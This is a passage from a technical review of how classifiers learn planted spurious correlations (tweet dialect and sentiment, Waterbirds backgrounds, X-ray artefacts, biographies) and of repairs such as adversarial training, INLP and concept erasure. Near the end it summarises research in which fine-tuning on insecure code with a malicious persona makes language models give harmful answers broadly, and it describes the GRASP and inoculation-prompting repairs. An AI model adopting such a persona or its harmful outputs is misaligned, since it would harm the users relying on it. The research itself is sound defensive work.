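A target of 0.4 did not help the gated model. The model receives each tweet's dialect label, so it can learn the reversed correlation much more fully than a classifier that has to infer dialect from the text. In the worked example, a skew of 0.4 produces a reversed gap of 19 points when the classifier receives the dialect label, but only about 9 when it doesn't.

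A different adjustment worked better for the gated model. After ordinary training on skewed data, Han and colleagues used development data to choose how much weight the model gave each of its two dialect encoders. The chosen settings gave the encoder for the opposite dialect 64% of the weight for tweets in one dialect and 99% for tweets in the other. This cut the gap to 7.1 points, the smallest in the paper's tweet results, with an accuracy of 73.5%. However, the method requires knowing the dialect of every tweet at test time.

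### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to keep dialect out of the representation. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict dialect from the encoder's output while the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder h and the sentiment classifier c minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

while the adversary minimises its own loss, L(adv(h(x)), z). The constant λ sets how strongly the encoder works against the adversary. In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* between the two networks passes the representation forward unchanged. During the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, it multiplies the adversary's signal by −λ. A change that would help the adversary therefore becomes a change that hinders it.

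Elazar and Goldberg first tried adversarial training on balanced tweets. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, as if the encoder had removed all information about dialect. They then trained a new attacker, with the same architecture, on the finished representations. At a point where the adversary scored 49.0%, the attacker scored 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Leakage without an adversary was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

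The encoder failed to hide dialect fully even in the tweets it was trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, the attackers still scored 62.2%, so memorisation alone does not explain the leakage. Rare words may partly explain it. The researchers compared tweets whose dialect at least nine of ten attackers identified correctly with tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The words in the first group were significantly rarer in the training data, so the encoder may have had too few chances to learn to hide them.

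Making the adversary larger didn't help with this pair of labels, and setting λ to 5 stopped the classifier from learning sentiment. Using five adversaries cut leakage to 54.8%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.8%. On the 80/20 data, leakage fell from 73.5% to 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five, but only to 70.8% with two. Elazar and Goldberg did not report TPR gaps for any of these classifiers.

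Han and colleagues suspected that the adversaries in such a group learn much the same thing. In *Diverse Adversaries*, they added a penalty for similarity between the adversaries' hidden representations:

L_diff = λ_diff Σ ‖h_iᵀ h_j‖², summed over pairs i ≠ j

The penalty is zero when the representations are at right angles, so each adversary has to use different evidence of dialect. At a skew of 0.8, three diverse adversaries raised accuracy to 74.5% and cut the combined gap to 18.5 points, compared with 74.3% and 22.2 points for one adversary. The diverse version took about 109 times as long to train as the uncorrected classifier (roughly an hour instead of 35 seconds). Reweighting to a skew of 0.4 produced a smaller gap.

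Skewed data also gives the adversary a misleading task. At a skew of 0.8, an adversary that detected sentiment perfectly and nothing else would predict dialect with 80% accuracy. The encoder could lower that accuracy only by hiding sentiment.

Results from *Balancing out Bias* suggest that it matters whether the adversaries train on balanced data. When Han and colleagues combined diverse adversaries with downsampling, so that the adversaries trained on balanced tweets, the gap was 14.3 points, compared with 23.2 for downsampling alone. When they combined them with reweighting, they left the adversaries' part of the loss unweighted, so the adversaries still trained on skewed data. The gap was then 18.9 points, only slightly below the 21.5 for reweighting alone.

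### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method introduced in *Null It Out*, works on a finished representation. It trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict dialect from the representation x. If the probe's weights are w, INLP replaces x with

x′ = x − [(w·x)/(w·w)] w

This deletes the part of x that lies along w. Since w·x′ is always 0, the probe can no longer distinguish the dialects. Other directions may still reveal dialect, so INLP trains another probe on x′, deletes its direction, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. The researchers then retrain the final layer to predict sentiment from what remains.

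A probe trained on skewed data could predict dialect by detecting sentiment, and INLP would then delete sentiment. To prevent this, the tweet experiment trained each probe only on happy tweets or only on sad ones.

The next table gives the paper's results in percentages and points. The last two columns estimate accuracy on balanced data by the same method as before, assuming a matched test set and equal gaps for happy and sad tweets.

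| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 75 | 19 | 16 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 74 | 29 | 22 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 66 | 38 | 24 | 73.4 | 61.2 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 67 | 45 | 15 | 70.5 | 62.5 |

At a skew of 0.8, INLP appears to lower accuracy by 17 points. About 9 of those points reflect the matched test set, where relying on dialect raises accuracy. The other 8 or so reflect a real loss of information about sentiment. At a skew of 0.5, accuracy falls by only one point, so the damage depends on the correlation.

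When Han and colleagues applied INLP at a skew of 0.8, accuracy on balanced data fell only from 71.6% to 68.5%, but the combined gap was still 33.8 points. They probably stopped after fewer rounds. More rounds remove more information about both dialect and sentiment, so INLP's results depend heavily on the number of rounds.

### Why removing dialect also removes sentiment

Kumar and colleagues prove that the margin effect described earlier, which can lead a sentiment classifier to use dialect it doesn't need, can also lead a dialect probe to use sentiment. This can happen if sentiment helps to predict dialect for the tweets closest to the probe's boundary.

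The proof starts with a clean probe, which uses only dialect features, and tilts it slightly. Let w be the clean probe's direction, with length 1, and let m be its margin. Let u be a direction of length 1 among the sentiment features. For a small number α, the tilted probe is

√(1 − α²) w + αu

If u alone places a boundary tweet at a distance δ on the correct side, that tweet's new distance from the boundary is

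√(1 − α²) m + αδ ≈ m − mα²/2 + αδ

The gain, αδ, is proportional to α and the loss to α², so a small enough tilt increases the margin. Tweets further from the boundary don't prevent this, because they stay outside the margin when the tilt is small.

Deleting a dialect direction that is tilted toward sentiment mixes the two kinds of information. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for sentiment (positive means happy) and one for dialect (positive means AAE), and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction moves a happy AAE tweet from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and a happy SAE tweet from (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the first number labelled both tweets correctly before the deletion. Afterwards it labels the AAE tweet sad and the SAE tweet happy, so the repair has made a fair classifier unfair. A second round would delete the only remaining direction.

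Kumar and colleagues checked this prediction with classifiers trained on tweets in only one dialect, which therefore could not have learned to rely on dialect. A good removal method should leave such classifiers almost unchanged. After INLP, their accuracy on the tweets fell below 60% at every skew tested except 0.5.

Stopping INLP early isn't necessarily safer. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words in sentences whose length correlated with the answer. At a correlation equivalent to a skew of 0.8, INLP made a clean classifier more sensitive to sentence length before its accuracy began to fall.

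These experiments kept the sentiment classifier fixed, whereas *Null It Out* retrained its last layer. Training each probe on a single sentiment should also make the tilt less likely, but accuracy in *Null It Out* still fell sharply at high skews. This may be because the network learned its hidden layer from skewed tweets and had already combined sentiment and dialect in the same directions. If so, no probe could separate them completely.

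Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training. They measured reliance on dialect by a "spuriousness score":

|1 − (accuracy on misaligned tweets)/(accuracy of a clean classifier on the same tweets)|

On the tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce this score, although in *Diverse Adversaries* it roughly halved the TPR gap. The experiments differ in at least two important ways. Kumar and colleagues trained the language encoder along with the classifier, while Han and colleagues kept DeepMoji frozen. Kumar and colleagues also chose the adversary's strength by how well it removed dialect, while Han and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best sentiment accuracy on development data. If that data was balanced, as it appears to have been, choosing by accuracy favoured classifiers that relied less on dialect, and someone with only skewed data could not have made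 the same choice.

### Why leakage and error gaps diverge

*Diverse Adversaries* gives the clearest comparison between hiding dialect and treating the dialects equally. All figures are percentages or points on balanced test data.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap, happy | Gap, sad | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
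| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

INLP removed much more dialect information from the hidden layer than any adversary did but left much larger error gaps, so choosing a repair by hidden-layer leakage would have meant choosing the one with the worst gaps.

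Leakage does limit the gap in one direction. If both gaps favour the aligned cells and average G points, the classifier's answers alone let an attacker guess the dialect correctly 50 + G/2 percent of the time, as shown earlier. An attacker with access to the hidden layer can work out those answers, so leakage to a capable attacker must be at least that high:

G ≤ 2 × (leakage − 50)

For INLP, a leakage of 66.6% allows an average gap of up to 33.2 points, and the actual average is 32.9. The classifier's answers therefore contained nearly all the dialect information that a linear attacker could still find. That makes sense, because the researchers fitted a new sentiment classifier to the altered representations of the same skewed tweets, in which any remaining dialect information would help predict the sentiment labels.

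With diverse adversaries, a hidden-layer leakage of 84.5% would allow an average gap of 69 points, but the actual average is 16.6. The hidden layer still contains much information about dialect, but the classifier makes little use of it. Leakage from the output is a better guide to the error gaps because it depends on how the classifier uses dialect. For privacy, the relevant measure is hidden-layer leakage, and Han and colleagues concluded from it that none of the methods offered meaningful protection.

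### Nonlinear erasure

INLP protects only against linear probes. In one test in *Null It Out*, a linear probe predicted gender from word representations with only 49.3% accuracy after INLP was applied, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Recent concept erasure methods are also designed to stop nonlinear attackers.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* describes LEOPARD, a method that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, selected to make the distributions of AAE and SAE tweets as similar as possible rather than just hard to separate linearly. With 15 of DeepMoji's dimensions left, a neural network's accuracy at predicting dialect fell from 88.0% to 57.2%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%, and the combined gap fell from 15.0 to 5.1 points. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, both reduced dialect accuracy further, to 53.7%, and kept sentiment accuracy higher, at 73.9%,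 but left larger gaps of about 7 points.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n tweets, they estimate it as

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity between each pair of representations, L contains the similarity between their dialect labels, and H subtracts the averages. With suitable measures of similarity, the true value is zero only if the representation and dialect are independent, in which case no attacker can predict dialect from the representation better than chance. Obliviator lowers this value gradually, and between steps it reshapes the representation so that the information worth keeping is easier to preserve. In tests with the language model BERT, it reduced leakage almost to chance,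 while competing methods left much more.

Akbari and colleagues used DeepMoji's representations of the tweets to test how skew affects erasure. As the skew grew, erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more for the same reduction in leakage. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly the representations depend on dialect in general.

More tweets with the same skew would not solve the problem. Suppose a representation treats the dialects equally, so that its distribution is A for happy tweets and B for sad tweets in both AAE and SAE. For the representation to be independent of dialect in the skewed data, the mixture for AAE must match the mixture for SAE:

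sA + (1 − s)B = (1 − s)A + sB

This simplifies to (2s − 1)(A − B) = 0. Unless s is 0.5, A and B must be identical, so the representation contains no information about sentiment. Perfect erasure on skewed tweets therefore requires either removing the information about sentiment or treating the dialects differently.

Balancing the data before erasure avoids this conflict. In *Balancing out Bias*, INLP alone gave 68.5% accuracy and a gap of 33.8 points, while INLP after downsampling gave 72.1% and 18.4 points. Downsampling also balanced the tweets used to train the classifier, so not all of the improvement came from better erasure.

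Simai and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on an assumption that the skewed data violate. Their method compresses each representation into a code and trains a decoder to reconstruct the original from the code and the dialect label. The training loss adds an HSIC penalty for dependence between the code and dialect. Because the decoder has the label, the code doesn't need to contain information about dialect. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of dialect, the code provably retains all the other information in the representation.

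The guarantee assumes that "everything else" is independent of dialect, but in skewed tweets sentiment is correlated with it. The researchers acknowledge that it is then impossible to erase dialect perfectly and also preserve everything else perfectly, although small violations of the assumption caused only small losses in their simulation. They also warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

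Saillenfest uses erasure to generate extra training data instead. His method, MUtE, maps AAE and SAE representations into a shared space. Reversing one of these maps turns an AAE representation into an estimate of its SAE counterpart, or vice versa. Training on 50,000 original representations and 50,000 estimated counterparts kept accuracy at 75.6% and cut the gap from 15.5 to 10.9 points. Using the erased representations directly cut the gap further, to 9.4 points, but lowered accuracy to 71.0%. Kumar and colleagues had recommended training on counterfactual examples as an alternative to removal methods.

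The LEOPARD and MUtE results come from data that appears to have no skew, so they show how well erasure reduces the gap that remains when dialect and sentiment are unrelated, not how well it undoes a planted correlation.

### A difference in accuracy that most repairs leave

The combined gap mixes two kinds of unequal treatment. On a balanced test set, let D be the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier answers "happy", and let A be the difference in its accuracy on them. If h is the gap for happy tweets in favour of AAE and k is the gap for sad tweets in favour of SAE, then D = (h + k)/2 and A = (k − h)/2, so

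(combined gap)² = (h² + k²)/2 = D² + A²

The uncorrected classifier in *Diverse Adversaries* has gaps of 31.8 and 48.4 points, so D is 40.1 points and A is 8.3. A is the difference between its accuracy on SAE tweets, about 75.7%, and on AAE tweets, about 67.4%. With diverse adversaries, D falls to 16.6 points but A is still 8.2, and with INLP or a single adversary, A is 7.8. These repairs made the classifier less likely to associate AAE with happiness but hardly changed its accuracy advantage on SAE.

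The erasure papers report enough data for the same calculation. They give demographic parity as a sum over both answers, so D is half their figure, and the formula then gives the last column. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Paper and method | Accuracy | Combined gap | Difference in "happy" answers (D) | Difference in accuracy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*: original | 75.8 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
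| FaRM | 73.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| KRaM | 73.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | 70.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Saillenfest: original | 75.8 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 7.9 |
| MUtE, erased representations | 71.0 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| MUtE, added counterparts | 75.6 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The difference of about 8 points appears again. These classifiers were probably trained on unskewed data, so the skew is unlikely to be the source. DeepMoji may represent mood less well in AAE, or emoji may be a less reliable guide to mood in that dialect. Removing dialect from the representation fixes neither problem. While the 8-point difference remains, the combined gap can't fall below 8 points, even if the classifiers label tweets in both dialects "happy" equally often.

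### Does fairness cost accuracy?

INLP seems to make classifiers fairer but less accurate, while reweighting and adversarial training made them both fairer and more accurate. Much of this difference comes from the test sets. As shown earlier, accuracy on a matched test set equals accuracy on a balanced one plus (s − 0.5) times the average gap. When the skew s is 0.8, reducing the average gap by 10 points lowers matched accuracy by 3 points if balanced accuracy stays the same.

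Diverse adversaries raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5% on balanced data. By this formula, the same repair would have lowered it from 83.6% to 79.5% on a matched test set. The two results are compatible because using dialect helps on the matched set, where its correlation with sentiment persists, but hurts on the balanced set, where the correlation has disappeared. Whether the repair appears to improve the classifier therefore depends on the test set.

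If the correlation persists in real use, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier. A classifier that labels the same share of tweets happy in both dialects can't exceed an accuracy of 1.5 − s, or 70% at a skew of s = 0.8. Equalized odds has no such ceiling and lowers accuracy only when the text is weak evidence of sentiment. In the worked example, ignoring dialect lowers matched accuracy from 83.7% to 75%.

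A classifier gains no accuracy from using dialect on a balanced test set, but a repair can still lower accuracy there if it deletes information about sentiment. LEOPARD's small gap came partly from this loss of accuracy. Assuming the same dialect had higher accuracy before and after erasure, accuracy fell from about 79.6% to 72.1% on that dialect and from 72.0% to 68.3% on the other, so the classifier became fairer by the usual measure but less accurate for both groups. With diverse adversaries, accuracy rose by about 3 points on each dialect.

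## The same design in images, medical scans and language models

Researchers can use the same design on other kinds of data if they have a main label, a second feature they can add or select for, training data in which the two are correlated, and test data in which they aren't. They have built such datasets from photographs, X-rays, biographies and restaurant reviews. Models learn the second feature in each kind of data, but by very different amounts. Some of the training sets have no examples that go against the correlation, which rules out several of the repairs that worked on the tweets.

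### Digits, birds and backgrounds

The early image versions used very simple planted features. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label in training but misleads on the test set. Wang and colleagues altered CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, so that some classes were mostly grey and others mostly coloured.

The images in Waterbirds look more like ordinary photographs. The main label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the planted feature is the background. In the training set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) explain in *SAGE* that a network trained on such pictures tends to classify by background and so does badly on a waterbird standing on land.

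On these images, researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any cell. A tweet classifier with accuracies of 90%, 60%, 60% and 80% in its four cells would score 60%. Unlike a gap in true positive rate (TPR), this figure can't improve just because a repair makes the classifier worse for the better-served group.

Luo and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds without using any background labels. They grouped the photographs in each class by visual similarity, trained an image generator to imitate each group, and added generated pictures of the rare groups. The method depends on the groups matching the backgrounds, and their purity on Waterbirds was 93.7%. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, purity was 72.5% and worst-group accuracy was 79.1%.

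### Tags and lines on chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag in the bottom-left corner and bright vertical lines. The main label was whether the X-ray showed an enlarged heart. They added each artefact independently, with probability p = 0.8 for positive scans and 1 − p = 0.2 for negative ones. In the test set, p was 0.5.

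This p is the same as the skew s in the tweet data, since 80% of positive scans have the tag and 80% of negative ones lack it. But only about 15% of the scans are positive, judging from the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that the researchers report for the unaltered scans, so the correlation between tag and diagnosis is about 0.47, compared with 0.6 for tweets at the same skew.

As with dialect at the same skew, a tag multiplies the odds of an enlarged heart by 4 and its absence divides them by 4, however rare the disease is. The researchers inserted the two artefacts independently, so both together multiply the odds by 16. From a starting probability of 15%, the artefacts alone raise the probability of an enlarged heart to 74% if both are present and lower it to 1% if neither is. If only one is present, the two effects cancel and the probability stays at 15%.

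Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, with p at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They treated the lines as a known artefact and the tag as a hidden one. The accuracy gap between scans with and without lines grew with p, as the gap between dialects did on the tweets. The gaps were much larger when they also divided the scans by the tag.

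This doesn't prove that the tag was the stronger shortcut. Someone who knows only about the lines groups scans that have both artefacts with scans that have only lines, and so averages a large adjustment with no adjustment. Any audit that leaves out one of two shortcuts will understate the gaps in this way. The tweet experiments divide the tweets only by dialect, so they could have the same problem if topic or neighbourhood also predicts sentiment.

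The researchers also looked for affected groups without using artefact labels, by clustering scans on the classifier's predictions and on features from a general-purpose image model. The clusters separated all four combinations of artefacts. On unaltered scans, they used the same method and found a group on which the classifier performed poorly and in which pacemakers were common. Retraining to improve performance on that group raised balanced accuracy on scans with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test scans had pacemaker annotations, so the standard error is around 3 points and the improvement could be due to chance.

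### Names in sentences about mood

*CausaLM* (2020) describes a cleaner test of what a classifier relies on. The main label is the mood of a sentence, such as anger, sadness, fear or joy, and the planted feature is the gender or race that a person's name suggests. The researchers generated 33,738 sentences, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", from templates. They chose the names to make three versions of the data, which they called balanced, gentle and aggressive.

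The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so they could change the name (and any pronouns), keep everything else the same, and measure how much the classifier's probabilities changed. The tweet data don't allow this test. The effect in the table is the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all moods, so a shift of 0.10 from joy to anger counts as 0.20.

| Planted feature | Version | Correlation with mood | Effect of changing the name | TPR gap |
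|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.003 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.014 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.003 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.049 |

As in the tweet experiments, the classifier relies more on the name as the correlation grows, and for gender there is some effect even without a correlation. The researchers attribute the remaining effect to BERT, the pretrained language model on which the classifier is built.

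The TPR gap, however, doesn't grow with the effect. For gender, it is 0.003 in both the balanced and the aggressive data, although the effect more than doubles. One reason may be that the TPR gap reflects only changed answers. The emotion word is usually enough to determine the mood, so a name can shift the probabilities without changing the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because relying on names probably did make the classifier get some answers wrong. On a balanced test set, the classifier trained on the aggressive gender data scored 92.4%, compared with 97.1% for one whose encoder was adversarially trained to remove gender information.

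Reliance doesn't always rise with the correlation either. In another experiment, the researchers used film reviews and added a correlation between positive sentiment and the share of adjectives. Deleting the adjectives had an effect of 0.397 in the original data and 0.376 in the gentle version, where the correlation was 0.4. The effect rose to 0.634 only in the aggressive version, where the correlation was 0.76. On the tweets, by contrast, a correlation of 0.4 doubled the TPR gap in *Null It Out*. Adjectives carry real information about sentiment, so the film review classifier already relied on them heavily before the researchers added a correlation.

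The name experiment also supports the earlier concern about iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the balanced data, removing race from BERT's representations with INLP shifted the predictions by 0.591, while changing the name shifted them by only 0.014, so INLP must have removed much more than race.

### Biographies without exceptions

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the online biographies from *Bias in Bios* but keeps only male professors and female nurses for training. The main label is profession and the planted feature is gender, so the skew is 100/0. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

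The results table gives the share of test answers that match the profession and the share that match the gender. Together these determine the accuracy on each kind of biography. If a is the accuracy on the combinations seen in training and m the accuracy on the other two, then

profession accuracy = (a + m)/2

agreement with gender = (a + 1 − m)/2

The last two columns come from solving these equations. All figures are percentages.

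| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 100/0 data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

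The uncorrected classifier gets three quarters of the female professors and male nurses wrong. Its last two columns differ by about 75 points, compared with 40 for tweet classifiers at a skew of 0.8.

The paper introduces a repair called SHIFT. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what such a feature responds to. The researchers inspected the 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. Retraining on the same 100/0 data then raised accuracy to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data, because without the gender features, the easiest way to fit the labels was to use the profession.

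This has since become a standard test for ways of finding features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores a repair by the share of the lost accuracy that it recovers:

score = (accuracy after repair − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

SHIFT scores 0.86 by this formula without retraining and 1.00 with retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also compares SHIFT with other methods on training and test sets of this kind.

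### Partial and total skews

At a skew of 0.8, one training tweet in five contradicts the dialect rule. These misaligned tweets are evidence that dialect doesn't determine sentiment, and a repair can give them more weight. At a skew of 0.99, a training set of 100,000 tweets has only 1,000 misaligned ones, and balancing the cells requires a weight of 50 for each, compared with 2.5 at 0.8. At a skew of 1, there are no misaligned tweets, so reweighting can't balance the cells.

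*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates a total skew with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds would both label every picture correctly. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers, but one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would.

Labels for the planted feature don't help either. In the 100/0 biographies, "female" and "nurse" pick out exactly the same people, so recording gender adds no information, and repairs that depend on such labels fail. Downsampling would leave no data. With a 100/0 split, the dialect probes in *Null It Out*, each trained on tweets of a single sentiment, would have examples of only one dialect and nothing to distinguish. An adversary couldn't remove dialect without also removing sentiment.

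Either feature fits the training data equally well only if a classifier can detect both perfectly. With noisy labels, the wrong feature fits better. If every happy tweet were in AAE and every sad one in SAE, a classifier given the dialect label could use it to classify every training tweet correctly, while one that judged mood from the text would be right about 76% of the time.

If both features fit perfectly, the choice between them depends on the network and its training. Shah and colleagues demonstrated a preference for simple features, which Lee and colleagues cite. Lee and colleagues also found that many methods designed for partial skews fail on more severely ambiguous data. The worked example for the tweets can't be used to predict which feature a network will use in this case, because more than one rule fits the training data perfectly.

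### Fine-tuned language models

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with a partial skew in fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model further on a narrower dataset. The language model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to certain two-part mathematics questions. The researchers varied the share of training answers to these questions that contained the phrase. The model never used the phrase when none of those answers contained it, and otherwise its rate of use varied with the share. Unlike a classifier, which has to choose one label, a text generator can reproduce a correlation at roughly the rate at which it occurs in training.

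In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) planted a much stronger correlation in restaurant reviews. The main label was a sentiment score from 0 to 4, and the planted feature was whether the review mentioned ambiance. They kept reviews that mentioned ambiance only if the score was 3 or 4, and other reviews only if the score was 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the shortcut easier to find. A mention of ambiance therefore fully predicted whether the score was high or low, though the model still had to read the review to choose between 3 and 4.

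The test set reversed the correlation, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores. This penalises the shortcut more than a balanced test set would, because a classifier that predicted high or low from ambiance alone would be right half the time on balanced data but never on a completely reversed set. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same collection of reviews. Its training data contain only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, and all 4,279 of its test reviews reverse that pattern.

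Wichers and colleagues countered the shortcut by describing it in the fine-tuning prompts, with an instruction such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", and left the instruction out afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to use the correlation when prompted to rather than by default. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Prompts that described the wrong feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

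The repaired model can still use the shortcut. When the researchers put the instruction to use it back into the prompt at test time, the model relied on ambiance more than one fine-tuned without the instruction. The method also works best when the original model already follows the instruction. Across prompts for the reviews, how strongly a prompt brought out the shortcut before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it prevented its use afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments with harmful traits, such prompts often failed to bring out the trait, possibly because the model refused.

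In the most recent work, the unwanted feature can be a trait of the model's own writing. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which every example contains insecure code written as if by someone hiding malicious intent. The task is writing the code, and the unwanted feature is the malicious persona. Models fine-tuned on this data give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models fine-tuned on the same code presented with an educational purpose don't, which suggests that the persona, rather than the code, causes the harmful answers.

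Their repair, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. After the first run, the researchers take the change in each weight matrix and find its strongest single component, uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. They discard that model and start again, removing the same component from every update g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the update lies along the component. The algebra resembles INLP's, but INLP deletes a direction from the representation, while GRASP leaves what the model has already learned and only blocks new learning along that component. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, which deletes an unwanted concept's direction from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, this method requires labels for the concept and can remove information the task needs.

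GRASP removed all of the measured misalignment in the insecure-code experiment and kept 98% of the task performance. When the training data was bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. In a third experiment, which fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, GRASP more than halved the model's drift to the right on unrelated political topics.

GRASP's guarantee assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and harder than the task does. The researchers argue that this is likely when the trait is improbable under the pretrained model, as a malicious persona would be. A more probable trait might not produce the strongest component, and GRASP could then block part of the task instead. They suggest inspecting the component before deciding whether to remove it.

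### The information each repair needs

When the skew is partial, a repair mainly has to find the rare examples, and it may not need human labels to do so. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose simple rules about the text, such as whether it contains a certain word. They kept a rule if its feature correlated with the labels and if editing that feature out changed the classifier's predictions. Retraining the last layer on data balanced by these rules gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on a set of online comments, the same as using human labels for the groups mentioned in the comments. They didn't plant these correlations, and the classifiers didn't use all of them. Of ten features in one language task, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six.

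With a total skew, the information has to come from outside the training set. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) discusses methods that get it from unlabelled examples. One of these, DivDis by Lee and colleagues, trains two classifiers on a shared network. Both must fit the training labels, and the method penalises them if their predictions on unlabelled new data depend on each other. For the biographies, one might learn gender and the other profession. Someone then labels a few of the examples they disagree on most and keeps the classifier that does better. In tests with total skews, DivDis with four such labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

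| Repair | Information it needs beyond the main labels | Can it work with a total skew? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or downsampling by cell | The planted feature for every training example | No |
| *SAGE* | A pretrained image model whose clusters match the planted feature | No, because there is no rare cluster to enlarge |
| *UNMASK* | Rules that a language model can propose and test | No, because its groups must include rare examples |
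| DivDis | Unlabelled examples in which the correlation is broken, and a few labels | Yes |
| SHIFT | Human judgement of which internal features are relevant | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the shortcut in words | Yes |
| GRASP | The assumption that the unwanted trait dominates the change in the weights | Yes, if the assumption holds |

None of these repairs corrects biased labels. Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, introduced this kind of bias by including gender and race in the formula that generated hiring outcomes for invented applicants. In the strongest version, gender alone multiplies the odds of being hired by about 6. Singh's repair penalises a classifier for changing its prediction when only an applicant's gender and race change. It reduced these prediction changes by more than 90% and lowered accuracy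 by around 5%. But the test labels came from the same biased formula, so a fairer classifier should lose some accuracy. In two of the four datasets, education also depended on gender, and switching the gender entry leaves education unchanged. A classifier could therefore pass this test and still favour one gender through education.

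## Whether an artificial skew can stand in for real bias

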